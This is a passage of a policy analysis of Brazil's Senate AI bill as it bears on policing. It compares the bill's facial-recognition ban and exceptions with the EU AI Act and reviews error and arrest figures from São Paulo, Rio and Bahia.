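| Number-plate reader | Neither class | It reads a vehicle's registration, which is not a body trait. Analysing drivers' movements for patterns would be high risk, and scoring them as likely traffickers would be prohibited. |
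| After-the-fact face search | Not expressly listed, best treated as high risk | The ban covers only live identification. Article 23 requires an impact assessment before a public body uses biometric identification. |
| One-to-one identity check | Neither class | It compares a person with the record of the identity they claim. Searching a whole database would be identification. |

After-the-fact face search is the most important uncertain case because detectives can use it in almost any investigation with an image. The 2023 bill listed all "biometric identification systems" as high risk, but the only biometric entry in the Senate text covers systems that read emotions. That entry exempts identity checks, which makes little sense because a system that only confirms who someone is does not read emotions. The exemption may be left over from a broader entry.

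Article 23 fills much of this gap. Its first paragraph requires public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric systems for identification, and to follow the bill's governance measures. This paragraph is better read as covering every biometric identification by a public body. A police force could object that Article 23 as a whole concerns high-risk systems, so the paragraph applies only if another provision already classes the search as high-risk. But Article 25 already requires an impact assessment for every high-risk system, so the paragraph would then add almost nothing. A regulator could remove the doubt by adding face searches to the list.

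The Senate text doesn't define "real time". A police force could record a crowd, wait ten minutes and then run every face against a watchlist. If that counts as after-the-fact identification, a short delay is enough to avoid the ban. The number of people searched and the possible consequences are nearly the same as in a live system, so the regulator or the courts would have good reason to treat it as live.

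The entry on emotion detection has a similar gap. It covers "biometric identification and authentication systems" that recognise emotions, and Article 4 defines biometric identification by its purpose of identifying an individual. A vendor could argue that the entry excludes software that reads stress in the voice of a suspect the police have already identified. On that reading, the entry would cover almost nothing, because few emotion detectors identify people. The evidence entry should still apply if officers use the result to judge whether a statement is true.

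### Who can change the high-risk list

Article 15 lets the National System for Regulation and Governance of AI, known as the SIA, specify the list and add new uses. The SIA is the network of regulators that the ANPD would coordinate. An addition must meet at least one of ten criteria. The ones most relevant to policing are:

- a high potential for material or moral harm, or for unlawful discrimination;
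- significant effects on a vulnerable group;
- how far the harm can be reversed;
- a history of causing harm;
- a lack of transparency that makes the system hard to supervise.

A record of wrongful arrests after false matches, for example, could justify adding after-the-fact face search. Another criterion is how the extent and probability of the risks compare with the expected benefits and existing safeguards, which a police force could use to oppose the addition.

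The sectoral authorities would draw up lists of specific uses that do or do not count as high risk, and the competent authority would publish a consolidated version. Before adding new uses, the regulators would have to allow public participation and analyse the impact of the change. They would also have to provide a transition period and hear the economic sectors affected. A developer or deployer that thinks its system's risk classification is too high could file a reasoned petition together with its preliminary assessment. The procedure suits industries with their own regulator, such as banking or medicine, better than it suits the police.

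Gomes defended the open list, arguing that a fixed one would become outdated and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were missing from it. In response to an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus, he strengthened the regulators' duty to justify additions.

The regulator can add uses to the high-risk list but not to the list of banned uses. The 2023 bill let the competent authority update both lists, but Articles 15 and 16 of the Senate text deal only with high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede describes the list of prohibited uses as open to additions, but nothing in those two articles supports this. If the regulator concluded that emotion detection in police interviews was unacceptable, it could impose conditions on it but would need Congress to ban it.

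### The dispute over purpose and breadth

Article 13 prohibits certain systems "with the purpose of" doing harmful things, including crime prediction. The coalition wants Congress to delete those words because a developer's intention is subjective and hard to prove. Its main example is software that can generate images of child sexual abuse. As the coalition reads the text, such software would remain legal if its makers had not built it for that purpose.

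The objection is strong for general image generators but matters less for crime prediction. The prediction ban refers to purpose in its opening phrase and again when it requires that the assessment serve to estimate the risk of offending. The coalition's proposed wording removes only the opening phrase, so a prosecutor would still have to show what the system was for. The product's manual, the contract and the scores on officers' screens would usually be enough. Deleting the phrase would help most when a vendor calls a product that produces risk scores a "case management" tool.

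Business-minded critics have made the opposite complaint, that the categories cover too much. The Senate committee held a hearing on the subject on 1 July 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024). In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, slides prepared for a Senate hearing, the technology lawyer Patricia Peck called the bans on harmful manipulation too generic. She objected to wording that covered conduct "likely" to cause harm, and the final text no longer contains it. She also warned that possible later reclassification creates uncertainty for long-term investments, and that the emotion recognition entry could raise costs for nurseries, schools and care homes.

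Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed an amendment, which the Senado Federal published, to narrow the high-risk list and avoid unnecessary regulatory costs. Gomes removed internet platforms from the list because the entry was too generic, but he kept the list open and left the police entries in place. Peck's concern about investment is reasonable for a company that sells one product for many uses, but it is a poor argument for exempting a police force, which chooses how to use a system and can stop using it.

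The coalition also wants stricter treatment of three of the high-risk police entries. It would ban prediction based on profiles. It cites research by the American news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a reoffending score that courts in the United States use. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of defendants in a Florida county found that COMPAS had labelled about 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against about 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

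Both findings can be true. When two groups have different recorded reoffending rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for each group will generally produce unequal rates of false alarms. The records also partly reflect whom the police choose to stop and arrest. The best argument for banning these scores rather than classifying them as high-risk is that an impact assessment can reveal the conflict between the two measures of fairness but cannot remove it. Supporters can answer that judges and officers also make biased predictions, and that people can at least measure the bias in a score. The Senate text matches the coalition's position, provided courts give the ban precedence over the profile entry.

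For crime analysis, the coalition would require police forces to anonymise data beforehand where possible and to follow the LGPD's principles of purpose, necessity and non-discrimination. Anonymisation is practical for a crime map, but it would defeat the purpose of searching a suspect's phone.

The proposal would ban emotion recognition on the grounds that people express emotions differently and facial features do not reliably reveal them. The ban covers "public or semi-open environments", with an exception for clinical treatment, and the wording also rules out predictive policing and automated behavioural assessment. An interview room at a police station is neither public nor semi-open. Unless the ban on behavioural assessment applies outside those environments, also deleting the high-risk entry could leave police interviews with less protection than under the Senate text.

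### The EU's law-enforcement list

The Brazilian entries resemble the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act more than the law the EU adopted in 2024. The proposal included a high-risk entry for police searches of large and complex datasets to find unknown patterns, and the 2023 Brazilian bill contained a close translation of it. The EU later dropped that entry, while Brazil kept a shorter version. Software that analyses seized phones could therefore be high risk in Brazil under that entry alone. To be high risk in the EU, it would have to fall under another entry, most likely the one on profiling.

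In the adopted Act, the law-enforcement part of Annex III lists five uses as high risk:

- assessing the risk that a person will become a victim of crime;
- polygraphs and similar tools;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing the risk of offending or reoffending, where profiling is not the sole basis, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

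The Brazilian list has no separate entry for victim assessments or polygraphs, but its evidence entry should cover a polygraph that officers use to test a statement.

The two laws differ most on prediction. The EU prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Its ban also excludes systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Brazilian ban has no such limits. A reoffending score that used verified facts about earlier offences, along with other material, could therefore be a high-risk system in the EU rather than a prohibited one.

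The EU text also handles the overlap better. Its law-enforcement entries apply only where other law permits the use, and its entry on reoffending expressly covers assessments that do not rest solely on profiling. If the Chamber wants to keep Brazil's stricter ban, it could adapt the first rule and state that Article 14 applies only to uses that Article 13 does not prohibit.

The Senate text and the EU Act both exempt certain listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. Under the EU Act, however, a listed system that profiles people is always high risk. The EU Act also requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its assessment before putting the system on the market, as CGI.br notes, and to register the system in an EU database. The Senate text has no such rule on profiling and does not require providers to document the claim. A police vendor in Brazil could therefore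 decide that its profiling tool only assists detectives and leave no written reasons for a regulator to check.

The EU is also clearer on after-the-fact face searches. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high risk, whether live or later, and excludes one-to-one checks. The Act's definition of "real time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the rules on live use by waiting ten minutes. For a later search targeting a suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Senate text has no comparable authorisation rule for after-the-fact searches. Brazil is stricter on scope, though, because the EU Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security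 as well as those for defence.

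## Live facial recognition: the ban and its exceptions

The Senate text's ban on live remote biometric identification is item IV of Article 13. Commentators often cite it as item VII, its number in an earlier draft, as Transparência Brasil still did in December 2025.

### The clause and its conditions

Article 13 forbids anyone to develop, implement or use AI for remote biometric identification, in real time, in spaces accessible to the public. Coalizão Direitos na Rede reprints the clause, with its four lettered exceptions, in its briefing for the Chamber's committee:

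- (a) Gathering evidence for a criminal investigation or trial. A judge must authorise the use beforehand and give reasons. There must be reasonable signs that someone committed or took part in an offence, no other available means of proof, and an offence that is not a minor one.
- (b) Searching for crime victims and missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
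- (c) Crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years, with immediate notice to a judge.
- (d) Recapturing defendants who have escaped, executing arrest warrants and enforcing restrictive measures ordered by a court.

Paragraph 2 of the article adds safeguards for all four exceptions. Any use must be proportionate and strictly necessary to serve the public interest, and must respect due process and judicial control. The principles and rights in the AI bill also apply, as do those in the LGPD where relevant, with special weight on the guarantee against discrimination. The responsible public official must review the software's inferences.

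The Justice Ministry's 2025 ordinance follows this list closely, so federal forces already work under similar rules. The bill would extend the list to every state and municipal force, regardless of how the force paid for its cameras, and a later minister could not revoke it.

Exception (a) is the strictest. It requires reasonable signs and no other means of proof, as does Law 9.296 of 1996, which governs wiretaps. But the wiretap law limits each authorisation to 15 days, renewable, while the AI clause sets no limit, so a judge could let a live search for a murder suspect run for months. The exception does not cover minor offences, which are misdemeanours and, in general, crimes with a maximum sentence of two years or less.

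Exception (b) does not require a judge's approval, a minimum level of seriousness or an end date. It also covers victims of any crime, whether or not they are in danger. Read literally, it would let police use street cameras to find a robbery victim who had failed to turn up as a witness.

Exception (c) depends on *flagrante delito*, which in Brazil is wider than "caught in the act". The Code of Criminal Procedure extends it to someone the police are chasing just after the crime, or find soon afterwards with the weapon or stolen goods. For crimes that continue over time, such as holding a kidnapped person captive or belonging to a criminal organisation, *flagrante* lasts as long as the crime does. The police could therefore claim that a suspected gang member is always in *flagrante*. A court should reject that argument because it would make exception (a), which requires prior authorisation,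 largely unnecessary for organised crime.

Exception (d) is the most likely to matter in practice. As under the ordinance, the police need no new authorisation, and the offence need not be serious. Some arrest warrants do not concern a crime. The Constitution allows courts to jail people who wilfully fail to pay child support, and the words "arrest warrants" include warrants for them.

The judicial control provided for in paragraph 2 is hard to reconcile with exceptions (b) and (d), under which no judge learns that a system is running. Someone arrested on a warrant will see a judge at a custody hearing, normally within 24 hours, but the thousands of other people whose faces the system checked that day will not, and most will never know they were checked.

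### How the exceptions grew

Pacheco's 2023 bill was much stricter with the police. AGORA, an American archive of AI legislation, has an English copy, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Article 15 allowed continuous remote identification in public spaces only if a federal law specifically provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. The use also had to serve one of three purposes: prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding crime victims or missing people, or dealing with a crime in progress. Congress had passed no such law, so Article 15 would have been a moratorium until it did.

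The Senate text removed the need for a separate law, required a judge's prior authorisation only in exception (a), and added arrest warrants to the exceptions. Under the 2023 wording, police might have obtained permission to look for one fugitive in one case, but they could not have checked every passer-by against a database of warrants, because that is not connected to an individual case.

The 2023 bill required an official to review the match "before taking any action against the identified person". The Senate text still requires a review but no longer specifies when, so an officer could stop someone because of an alert, take them to a police station and check the match there. Since the review exists to prevent wrongful stops, a court should interpret the rule as still requiring it before any action, but the Chamber could simply restore the missing words.

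The ban became wider in other respects. The 2023 article covered only the use of these systems, and only in public security. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and several partner groups complained that the committee's preliminary text would still let companies develop and distribute systems that nobody could lawfully use. The Senate text covers development but does not mention distribution.

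The four exceptions predate the final negotiations of December 2024. They appear, in almost the same words, as item VII of an earlier draft, which Peck quoted in her slides for a Senate hearing. A coalition of digital-rights groups objected at the time. In an open letter reported in Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, the coalition called the bill a good guide for regulating AI but asked for a ban on facial recognition by law enforcement.

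Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, wants looser rules. In late 2025 he called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said that limiting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security, according to Transparência Brasil and its partners, who asked him to reconsider. His objection is puzzling if he meant searches to enforce warrants, because exception (d) already allows those with hardly any conditions. The main policing rules he could still relax are the requirement for a judge's authorisation in (a) and the sentence threshold in (c).

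He could also relax the rule for private users. Peck pointed out that the ban covers all publicly accessible spaces, while the exceptions concern only public security and the courts. She asked how it would affect shopping centres, bank branches, schools, stadiums and drones that guard farms. On a plain reading, a supermarket that compares every customer with a list of suspected shoplifters would break the law. Peck wanted the bill to mention video surveillance with remote biometrics for security protocols, for carrying out contracts and legal duties, and for protecting vulnerable people. A shop could justify almost any use as a security protocol, so her wording would remove most of the ban's effect on private users.

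### The dispute over the missing risk class

Transparência Brasil and its partners argue that the exceptions cover every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. The coalition's briefing, written a few months earlier, said that they would regularise a good part of those uses. The briefing's narrower claim is right, because the exceptions cover searches for missing people and people with open warrants, but not watchlists of people the police merely want to monitor, such as suspects without a warrant or former prisoners who have served their sentences. A force with such names on its list would have to delete them or get a judge's approval for them, case by case, under exception (a).

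Like the ordinance, the exceptions set no limit on scale, so a lawful search for one person can include scanning everyone in a railway station. The clause contains no explicit limit on mass surveillance, although Brasil de Fato's report on the Senate vote listed one among the new rules. The nearest thing to a limit is the requirement that use be proportionate and strictly necessary. A court could interpret that requirement as a real restriction, but probably only years after the cameras were installed.

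The coalition also complains that the permitted uses fall into a "normative limbo" because the bill does not specify their risk level or governance rules. It is right about the risk level. Article 14, the high-risk list, omits the 2023 bill's entry for biometric identification, so it does not cover live searches exempt from the ban in Article 13. Under a literal reading, software that looks for fugitives in a crowd would belong to the same residual group as a spam filter, while software that ranks job applicants would be high risk.

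Some governance rules do apply, despite the claim that none do. Paragraph 2 requires human review and respect for the bill's principles and rights. The impact assessment in Article 23 should apply too, although a police force could object, as with after-the-fact searches, that the article covers only high-risk systems. Even if the police lost that argument, the company that built the software would not have the special duties of a high-risk developer, because Article 23 binds only public bodies. The company would have only the general duty in Article 13 to take measures against prohibited uses, such as designing the watchlist to accept a name only with a valid warrant number.

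Pablo Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber's special committee, also described the exceptions as a regulatory limbo. Nunes coordinates CESeC, a research centre on public security. He asked for a general ban, and proposed several safeguards for any use that remained:

- the duties of high-risk systems, including continuous impact assessment, independent audits and a way to contest results;
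- a specific law before any exceptional use;
- oversight shared between the ANPD, the National Council of Justice, police ombudsmen and human rights councils;
- regular review, with published performance figures.

Requiring a specific law would restore the 2023 rule, but the Chamber would have to support that. Extending the high-risk duties needs only a new entry in Article 14 covering live identification in the situations that Article 13 permits. That would end the dispute over Article 23 and apply the duties to developers as well. The police would keep every power the Senate gave them, so even a rapporteur who finds the text too restrictive could accept the change. If Congress does nothing, the regulators could add the entry.

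The coalition's own redraft also has problems. It deletes the four exceptions but adds that the ban applies to identification for public security purposes, which would exempt shops, banks and stadiums that the Senate text covers. It also keeps paragraph 2, which requires that uses under item IV be proportionate and necessary. A police lawyer could argue that this requirement implies some of those uses are allowed.

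### Four cases

If a city connects its street cameras to the arrest warrant database and runs them all day, exception (d) covers the search, and the city needs no judge's permission. An official must review each match, and the city should carry out the impact assessment in Article 23. The city also has to update the watchlist daily to stay within the law, because the exception does not cover searching for someone whose warrant a court has withdrawn. The city's case is weakest on strict necessity. It would have to explain why it needs every camera at every hour, including those outside clinics and schools, to find people whose home addresses the police may already have.

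Suppose the police scan everyone who enters a fenced-off carnival street party. Searching for people with warrants would be legal on the same basis, and easier to defend because the search ends when the party does. If the police also loaded photographs of 200 people with past convictions for pickpocketing, none of whom had a warrant or was committing a crime, no exception would apply. A judge could authorise a search for one of them only if there were reasonable signs that the person was involved in a particular offence. If someone robbed a partygoer inside the fence, officers could take the robber's face from the footage and search for it live under exception (c), but they would have to tell a judge at once. No exception would allow a private organiser to use the same system to keep out banned guests.

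If a six-year-old disappears at a bus station, exception (b) plainly allows the police to add her photograph to the system without waiting for a judge. But the same wording covers adults. A man who beats his wife can report her missing after she flees, and the police may then use the cameras to find her and tell him where she is. Nothing in the exception requires the police to ask why someone left, or to keep a found adult's location from the person who reported her. The necessity test should lead a careful officer to ask, but a written rule would be safer.

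If the police film a march to find out who is taking part, they may not use live identification, because no exception covers that purpose. This is the clearest protection in the clause, but it is easy to get around. The exceptions do not exclude demonstrations, so the police could put cameras along the route and scan every marcher to look for people with warrants. If someone smashes a public bus shelter, the police could use exception (c), because damage to public property carries up to three years in prison. They could also record the march and search the images the next day, which the ban does not cover. Nunes warned the committee about the intimidation of protesters and political opponents, and marchers who fear being identified have little reason to fear it less if it happens a day later.

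### The case for police use

Soares (2024), a member of São Paulo's public prosecution service, argues in his master's thesis, *Reconhecimento facial em tempo real e segurança pública*, for strict regulation rather than an outright ban. He treats public security as a fundamental right, so the state owes it to victims and everyone else to prevent and investigate crimes, and live identification may help it find fugitives, suspects and victims. He accepts that the technology makes mistakes and that its biases mainly affect women and Black people, but concludes that narrow permitted uses with firm limits best balance the rights on each side.

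Supporters of exception (d) also argue that a judge has already ordered the person's arrest. They add that officers have always carried photographs of wanted people, and that nobody thinks an officer who looks at the faces of passers-by violates their rights.

The comparison fails because a constable looks at some faces and forgets them, while a camera network measures all of them and can keep a record. Transparência Brasil and its partners say that checking the whole population against criminal databases imposes a collective "penalty of suspicion" and so violates the presumption of innocence. This is a good objection to a permanent network but a weak one to a two-hour search of the station where a child went missing, because that search treats nobody as a suspect.

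The systems' effectiveness is also disputed. Nunes cites a study that found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators after the city began using facial recognition cameras. This finding weakens Ribeiro's general appeal to public security, but it does not refute the case for exception (d), because cameras can find fugitives without lowering the crime rate. Transparência Brasil and its partners want a regulatory impact assessment, independent studies and a public consultation before any policy based on facial recognition. They cite the Law of Introduction to the Norms of Brazilian Law, which requires public authorities to consider the practical consequences of their decisions.

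The coalition's ban would have no exceptions, even for missing children. It would hinder the search for a missing child, but less than it seems, because it covers only live searches. Police could still search the last hour's recordings from a bus station for the child's face. The delay would matter a great deal in a kidnapping and much less in the hunt for someone who has been on the run for three years. For the same reason, a total ban on live identification would protect the public less than its supporters hope unless Congress also regulated searches of recordings.

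Soares's position seems the better one, but the Senate text does not meet his standard. Strict regulation would have to limit when, where and for how long a system runs, and paragraph 2 leaves those limits to the police and, eventually, the courts.

### The separate facial recognition bill

While the AI bill waited, the Chamber passed PL 1828/2023, a shorter bill on facial recognition. Rodrigo Gambale, a deputy from São Paulo, wrote it, and its rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. of Alagoas, rewrote it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) listed it for the sessions beginning on 14 July 2026. It had gone to the Senate by the end of August. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023) records that the Senate registered it on 1 September, when it was awaiting referral.

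The bill sets general rules for public bodies and for operators of essential public services, so a private company that runs a metro line would have to follow them. The version that Bulhões took to the floor allows facial recognition cameras in:

- bus, train and metro stations;
- train carriages and platforms;
- streets and other public roads;
- public offices and buildings.

Operators must be transparent, keep the data secure and respect fundamental rights. Public bodies and transport companies may sign agreements to modernise and connect their systems. Under a separate rule, a search for a missing person requires a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, and it must have a fixed duration and be auditable.

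The text also prohibits mass surveillance. If that includes scanning everyone who passes, the ban cancels the permission for live watchlist cameras, which have to scan every passing face. Courts avoid readings that make half a law pointless, so they would more likely apply the ban to something beyond the scan itself, such as storing the movements of people who are not on any list or following them from camera to camera. That rule would still be useful, and the AI bill has nothing as direct, but it would not stop a city from checking every face on every street.

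The two bills can work together if PL 1828/2023 governs where cameras may go and how operators must run them, and Article 13 governs what the police may look for. A metro camera would then be legal only if it stood in a permitted place and served one of the four exceptions. For missing people, the formal request, the fixed period and the audit would add some of the conditions that exception (b) lacks. A violent husband could still request a search for a wife who had fled him, because he is a relative, but an audit might at least reveal what he did.

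The bills can pass in either order, but the order could affect how courts resolve a conflict between them. In Brazil, a later law overrides an earlier one where the two are incompatible, while special rules can coexist with general ones. If PL 1828/2023 passed second, a city could argue that Congress had deliberately allowed facial recognition on all public roads, whatever the purpose, and that the special law prevailed. Senators can defeat that argument by adding a sentence that makes the bill's permission subject to Article 13, but the amended bill would then have to go back to the Chamber.

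PL 1828/2023 would also be a federal law specifically on police use of these cameras, which the 2023 version of the AI bill required and Nunes still wants. It would only partly meet that demand, because Nunes asked for robust safeguards and a general promise of transparency is not a robust safeguard. Like the AI bill, it should survive the change of legislature, since the Senate's standing rules exempt bills that came from the Chamber from being shelved at the end of the term.

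### The EU's conditions compared

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has restricted live identification by police since February 2025. Like the Brazilian clause, it sets out a prohibition with exceptions. The purposes it allows look similar (victims and missing people, threats to life, and criminal suspects), but its conditions are far tighter.

| Condition | Senate text, Article 13 | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
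|---|---|---|
| Whom the ban binds | Everyone, including private companies | Law enforcement uses only |
| Separate law | Not needed | Each member state must pass one before its police can use the exceptions |
| Victims | Victims of any crime | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation |
| Missing people | Allowed | Allowed |
| Threats | Grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat |
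| Suspects | Any offence that is not minor, or a crime in progress with a sentence above two years | Listed serious offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Arrest warrants | Any warrant | Only for the listed offences |
| Authorisation | From a judge beforehand for (a), notice to a judge for (c), neither for (b) and (d) | From a judge or independent authority for every use, with a request within 24 hours in urgent cases |
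| Time, place and people | No stated limits beyond proportionality | The authorisation must limit all three |
| Impact assessment | Required by Article 23, on the better reading | Required before use |
| Registration | None in the clause | In an EU database, afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Notice to regulators | None | To the market surveillance and data protection authorities, for each use |
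| Human check | A public official reviews the inference | No decision that harms someone legally may rest on the output alone |
| Class of permitted uses | None | High risk |

The EU's list of offences includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery and drug trafficking. Police in an EU country could ask permission to use live identification to find a convicted murderer on the run, but not someone who owed child support or had stolen a bicycle. Brazilian police could use it to find either one with a warrant.

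The EU rule also deals better with urgency. The Senate text waives authorisation for a missing child, presumably because there is no time to find a judge. The EU lets the police start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Brazilian police would lose no time under such a rule, and a judge could notice when an adult reported missing did not want her family to find her.

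Brazil's bill is stricter than the EU AI Act in two ways. Its ban also covers private companies, whose use of the technology the EU regulates mainly through data protection law, and exception (a) applies only when no other evidence can be obtained. The EU Act's requirement of strict necessity comes close to that second limit.

Soares thought the EU rules broadly took human rights into account, but were too general in places and likely to leave gaps because they do not address some risks particular to live identification. He proposed additional safeguards for Brazil. The Senate weakened the safeguards instead. The 2023 bill, which required a separate law and a judge's authorization in every case, was closer to Article 5 than the text the Senate approved.

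The Chamber could adopt some of the EU's conditions without burdening the police much. Registration, notice to the ANPD and a 24-hour deadline for exception (b) would mostly add paperwork. Limits on time and place would restrict the police much more, because a permanent citywide network could not operate under an authorisation that had to name a period and an area. Cities that have already paid for such networks would resist these limits, and judging by his remark, Ribeiro would too.

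## What Brazilian deployments show about errors and results

Many Brazilian cities already scan faces in the street, and some authorities publish the outcomes of the camera alerts. The most detailed figures come from São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. Neither set includes the number of faces scanned, so they can't show how often the software itself is wrong.

### How many people the cameras cover

The main national survey is *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), by CESeC and the DPU, the federal public defenders' office. The researchers surveyed the 26 states and the Federal District between July and December 2024, and all but four answered. They counted 376 active facial recognition projects in April 2025, as Rodrigues (2025) reported for the state news agency Agência Brasil. Those projects could watch almost 83 million people, about 40 per cent of the population. By September 2025 the count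 had reached 442 projects and 87 million people, according to Nunes, whose centre runs the monitoring project O Panóptico.

According to its *Metodologia de Monitoramento*, O Panóptico compiles these numbers from news sites, official gazettes, transparency portals, social media and freedom of information requests. It counts a project as active from the tender stage, so some active projects have not yet scanned anyone. The population estimate includes only projects in testing or in use, but it counts everyone in each municipality with cameras in public places, even a town with one camera at its bus station. The figure of 87 million is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the number of people the police scan.

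The study's spending total of R$160 million is almost certainly too low. Transparência Brasil and its partners put spending in Bahia alone at R$600 million since 2019, and São Paulo's city government pays about R$10 million a month for its system.

### São Paulo

The Metropolitan Civil Guard, a city force, operates Smart Sampa, the city of São Paulo's camera network. The network had 40,000 cameras in September 2025, half of them private ones that businesses, apartment blocks and households had agreed to connect. By October 2026 it had 50,000, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026).

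The city has published two detailed accounts of its facial recognition stops, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* and Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*. Together they cover the year to 22 November 2025. Guards stopped 2,580 people after alerts, and police arrested 2,351 of them. Guards released 18 on the spot and took the other 211 to a police station, where police let them go for one of three reasons:

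- 141 had a warrant that was no longer valid but still appeared in the national warrant database.
- 59 were not the person the software had matched them with.
- 11 had faulty records, such as two different photographs under one name.

AFP reported in Malay Mail (2026) that an 80-year-old man spent hours in custody in December 2025 because the city's facial recognition system confused him with a rapist. A month earlier, armed police burst into a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient whose warrant had expired. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, replied that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake". The city also says that no facial recognition error has led to an arrest, which is true only if "arrest" means a formal arrest at the station. It blames the courts for the outdated warrants, since the state courts feed the database and the National Council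 of Justice manages it.

*Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026), an opinion column drawing on reporting by Núcleo Jornalismo, describes a man's arrest at a public health clinic. The city celebrated the arrest on its YouTube channel. At a custody hearing the next day, a judge noticed that the 2018 warrant had stayed active while the man was already serving his sentence under an open regime. The São Paulo state court awarded him R$5,000. Because the error came to light only at the hearing, the city may have recorded the case as a successful arrest. If so, its total of 2,351 arrests could include other mistakes of this kind.

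Many of the valid warrants have little to do with violent crime. In the second six months, police arrested 113 people for robbery, 98 for drug trafficking and 38 for homicide, but 595 of the 1,198 arrests were classed as "other". Nearly all of those were for unpaid child support, according to a critical report cited by AFP. Child support also accounts for 71 of the 141 outdated warrants, perhaps because a debtor can pay before the court cancels the warrant.

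Arrests also seem to be slowing. The system led to about 200 arrests of fugitives a month in 2025. AFP reported a total of 3,000 in March 2026 and the city reported 3,629 in October, so the rate between those dates was about 90 a month, even though the network had grown by 10,000 cameras. That rate is approximate because AFP's figure is probably rounded. Arrests may have slowed because the easiest fugitives to find are already in prison.

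São Paulo has also had trouble protecting the data. The state's police opened an inquiry in November 2026 after restricted information had been exposed online for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

### Rio de Janeiro and Bahia

Rio's military police use software from NTechLab, a Russian company, on 173 cameras. Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Reconhecimento Facial*, examined the 1,312 alerts about fugitives that the system produced in central Rio in 2024. All four researchers are officers in the force, and they looked for ways to make the system more effective. They report unflattering numbers all the same:

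| Outcome of the alert | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police did not find the person | 753 | 57.3% |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% |
| Right person, but no valid warrant | 139 | 10.6% |
| Wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Released because of election-period rules | 8 | 0.6% |

Officers stopped 501 people and made 248 arrests. About three-fifths of those arrests were for unpaid child support, and 13 were for homicide or femicide.

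Daiane de Souza Melo, who coordinates racial equality policy for the city of Nova Iguaçu, was one of the people Rio's system wrongly identified. It happened in April 2024 while she was attending a state conference on racial equality, Brasil de Fato reported. That month, in the north-eastern state of Sergipe, police took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a Black personal trainer, out of the stands during the state football final. They searched him roughly and questioned him before telling him the system had mistaken him for a fugitive. The state government then suspended police use of the technology. CESeC documented 24 such failures between 2019 and April 2025. São Paulo alone recorded 59 in a year, so most cases evidently never become public.

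Bahia adopted facial recognition early, and the best-known figures on its results come from a single four-day street carnival in Feira de Santana. The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that CESeC coordinates, reported in 2019 that cameras there captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, from which police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests. More than 96 per cent of the alerts led to neither. Nunes questions whether cameras were the right priority, saying that in some of the state's towns with facial recognition, fewer than 5 per cent of homes have sewerage or similar basic sanitation.

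### Where the errors come from

São Paulo's reports attribute facial recognition errors to poor reference photographs, identical twins and siblings, and strangers who look alike. A person who isn't carrying a valid identity document is harder to clear on the spot.

The similarity threshold determines how many of these resemblances reach an officer. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. São Paulo raised its threshold from 90 to 92 per cent in early February 2025, and facial recognition errors fell from 17 in the two and a half months before to 6 in the three and a half months after. Each vendor has its own scale, so Rio's threshold of 77 per cent does not make its system laxer than São Paulo's. A score of 92 per cent also does not mean a 92 per cent chance of a correct match.

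São Paulo's improvement did not last. In the following six months, at the same threshold, it recorded 36 face errors. The city attributes this to a watchlist that had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000 and to additional cameras. This makes sense, because the software compares every passer-by with every face on the list. Doubling the list roughly doubles the chances of a false match, unless the software adjusts for the list's size, and doubling the cameras has roughly the same effect. Error rates that a police force measures with a short list may therefore not hold after it adds names.

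Outdated warrants are a different problem, because the software may match a face correctly and still lead officers to stop someone no court is seeking. Better cameras would not have prevented any of the 141 such cases in São Paulo.

### One million faces

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted, and the system detects 80 per cent of the wanted people. It produces 80 correct alerts and misses 20 people. The number of false alerts depends on how often the system matches one of the other 999,900 people with somebody on the watchlist:

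| False match rate per person scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 10 | 80 | 89% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |

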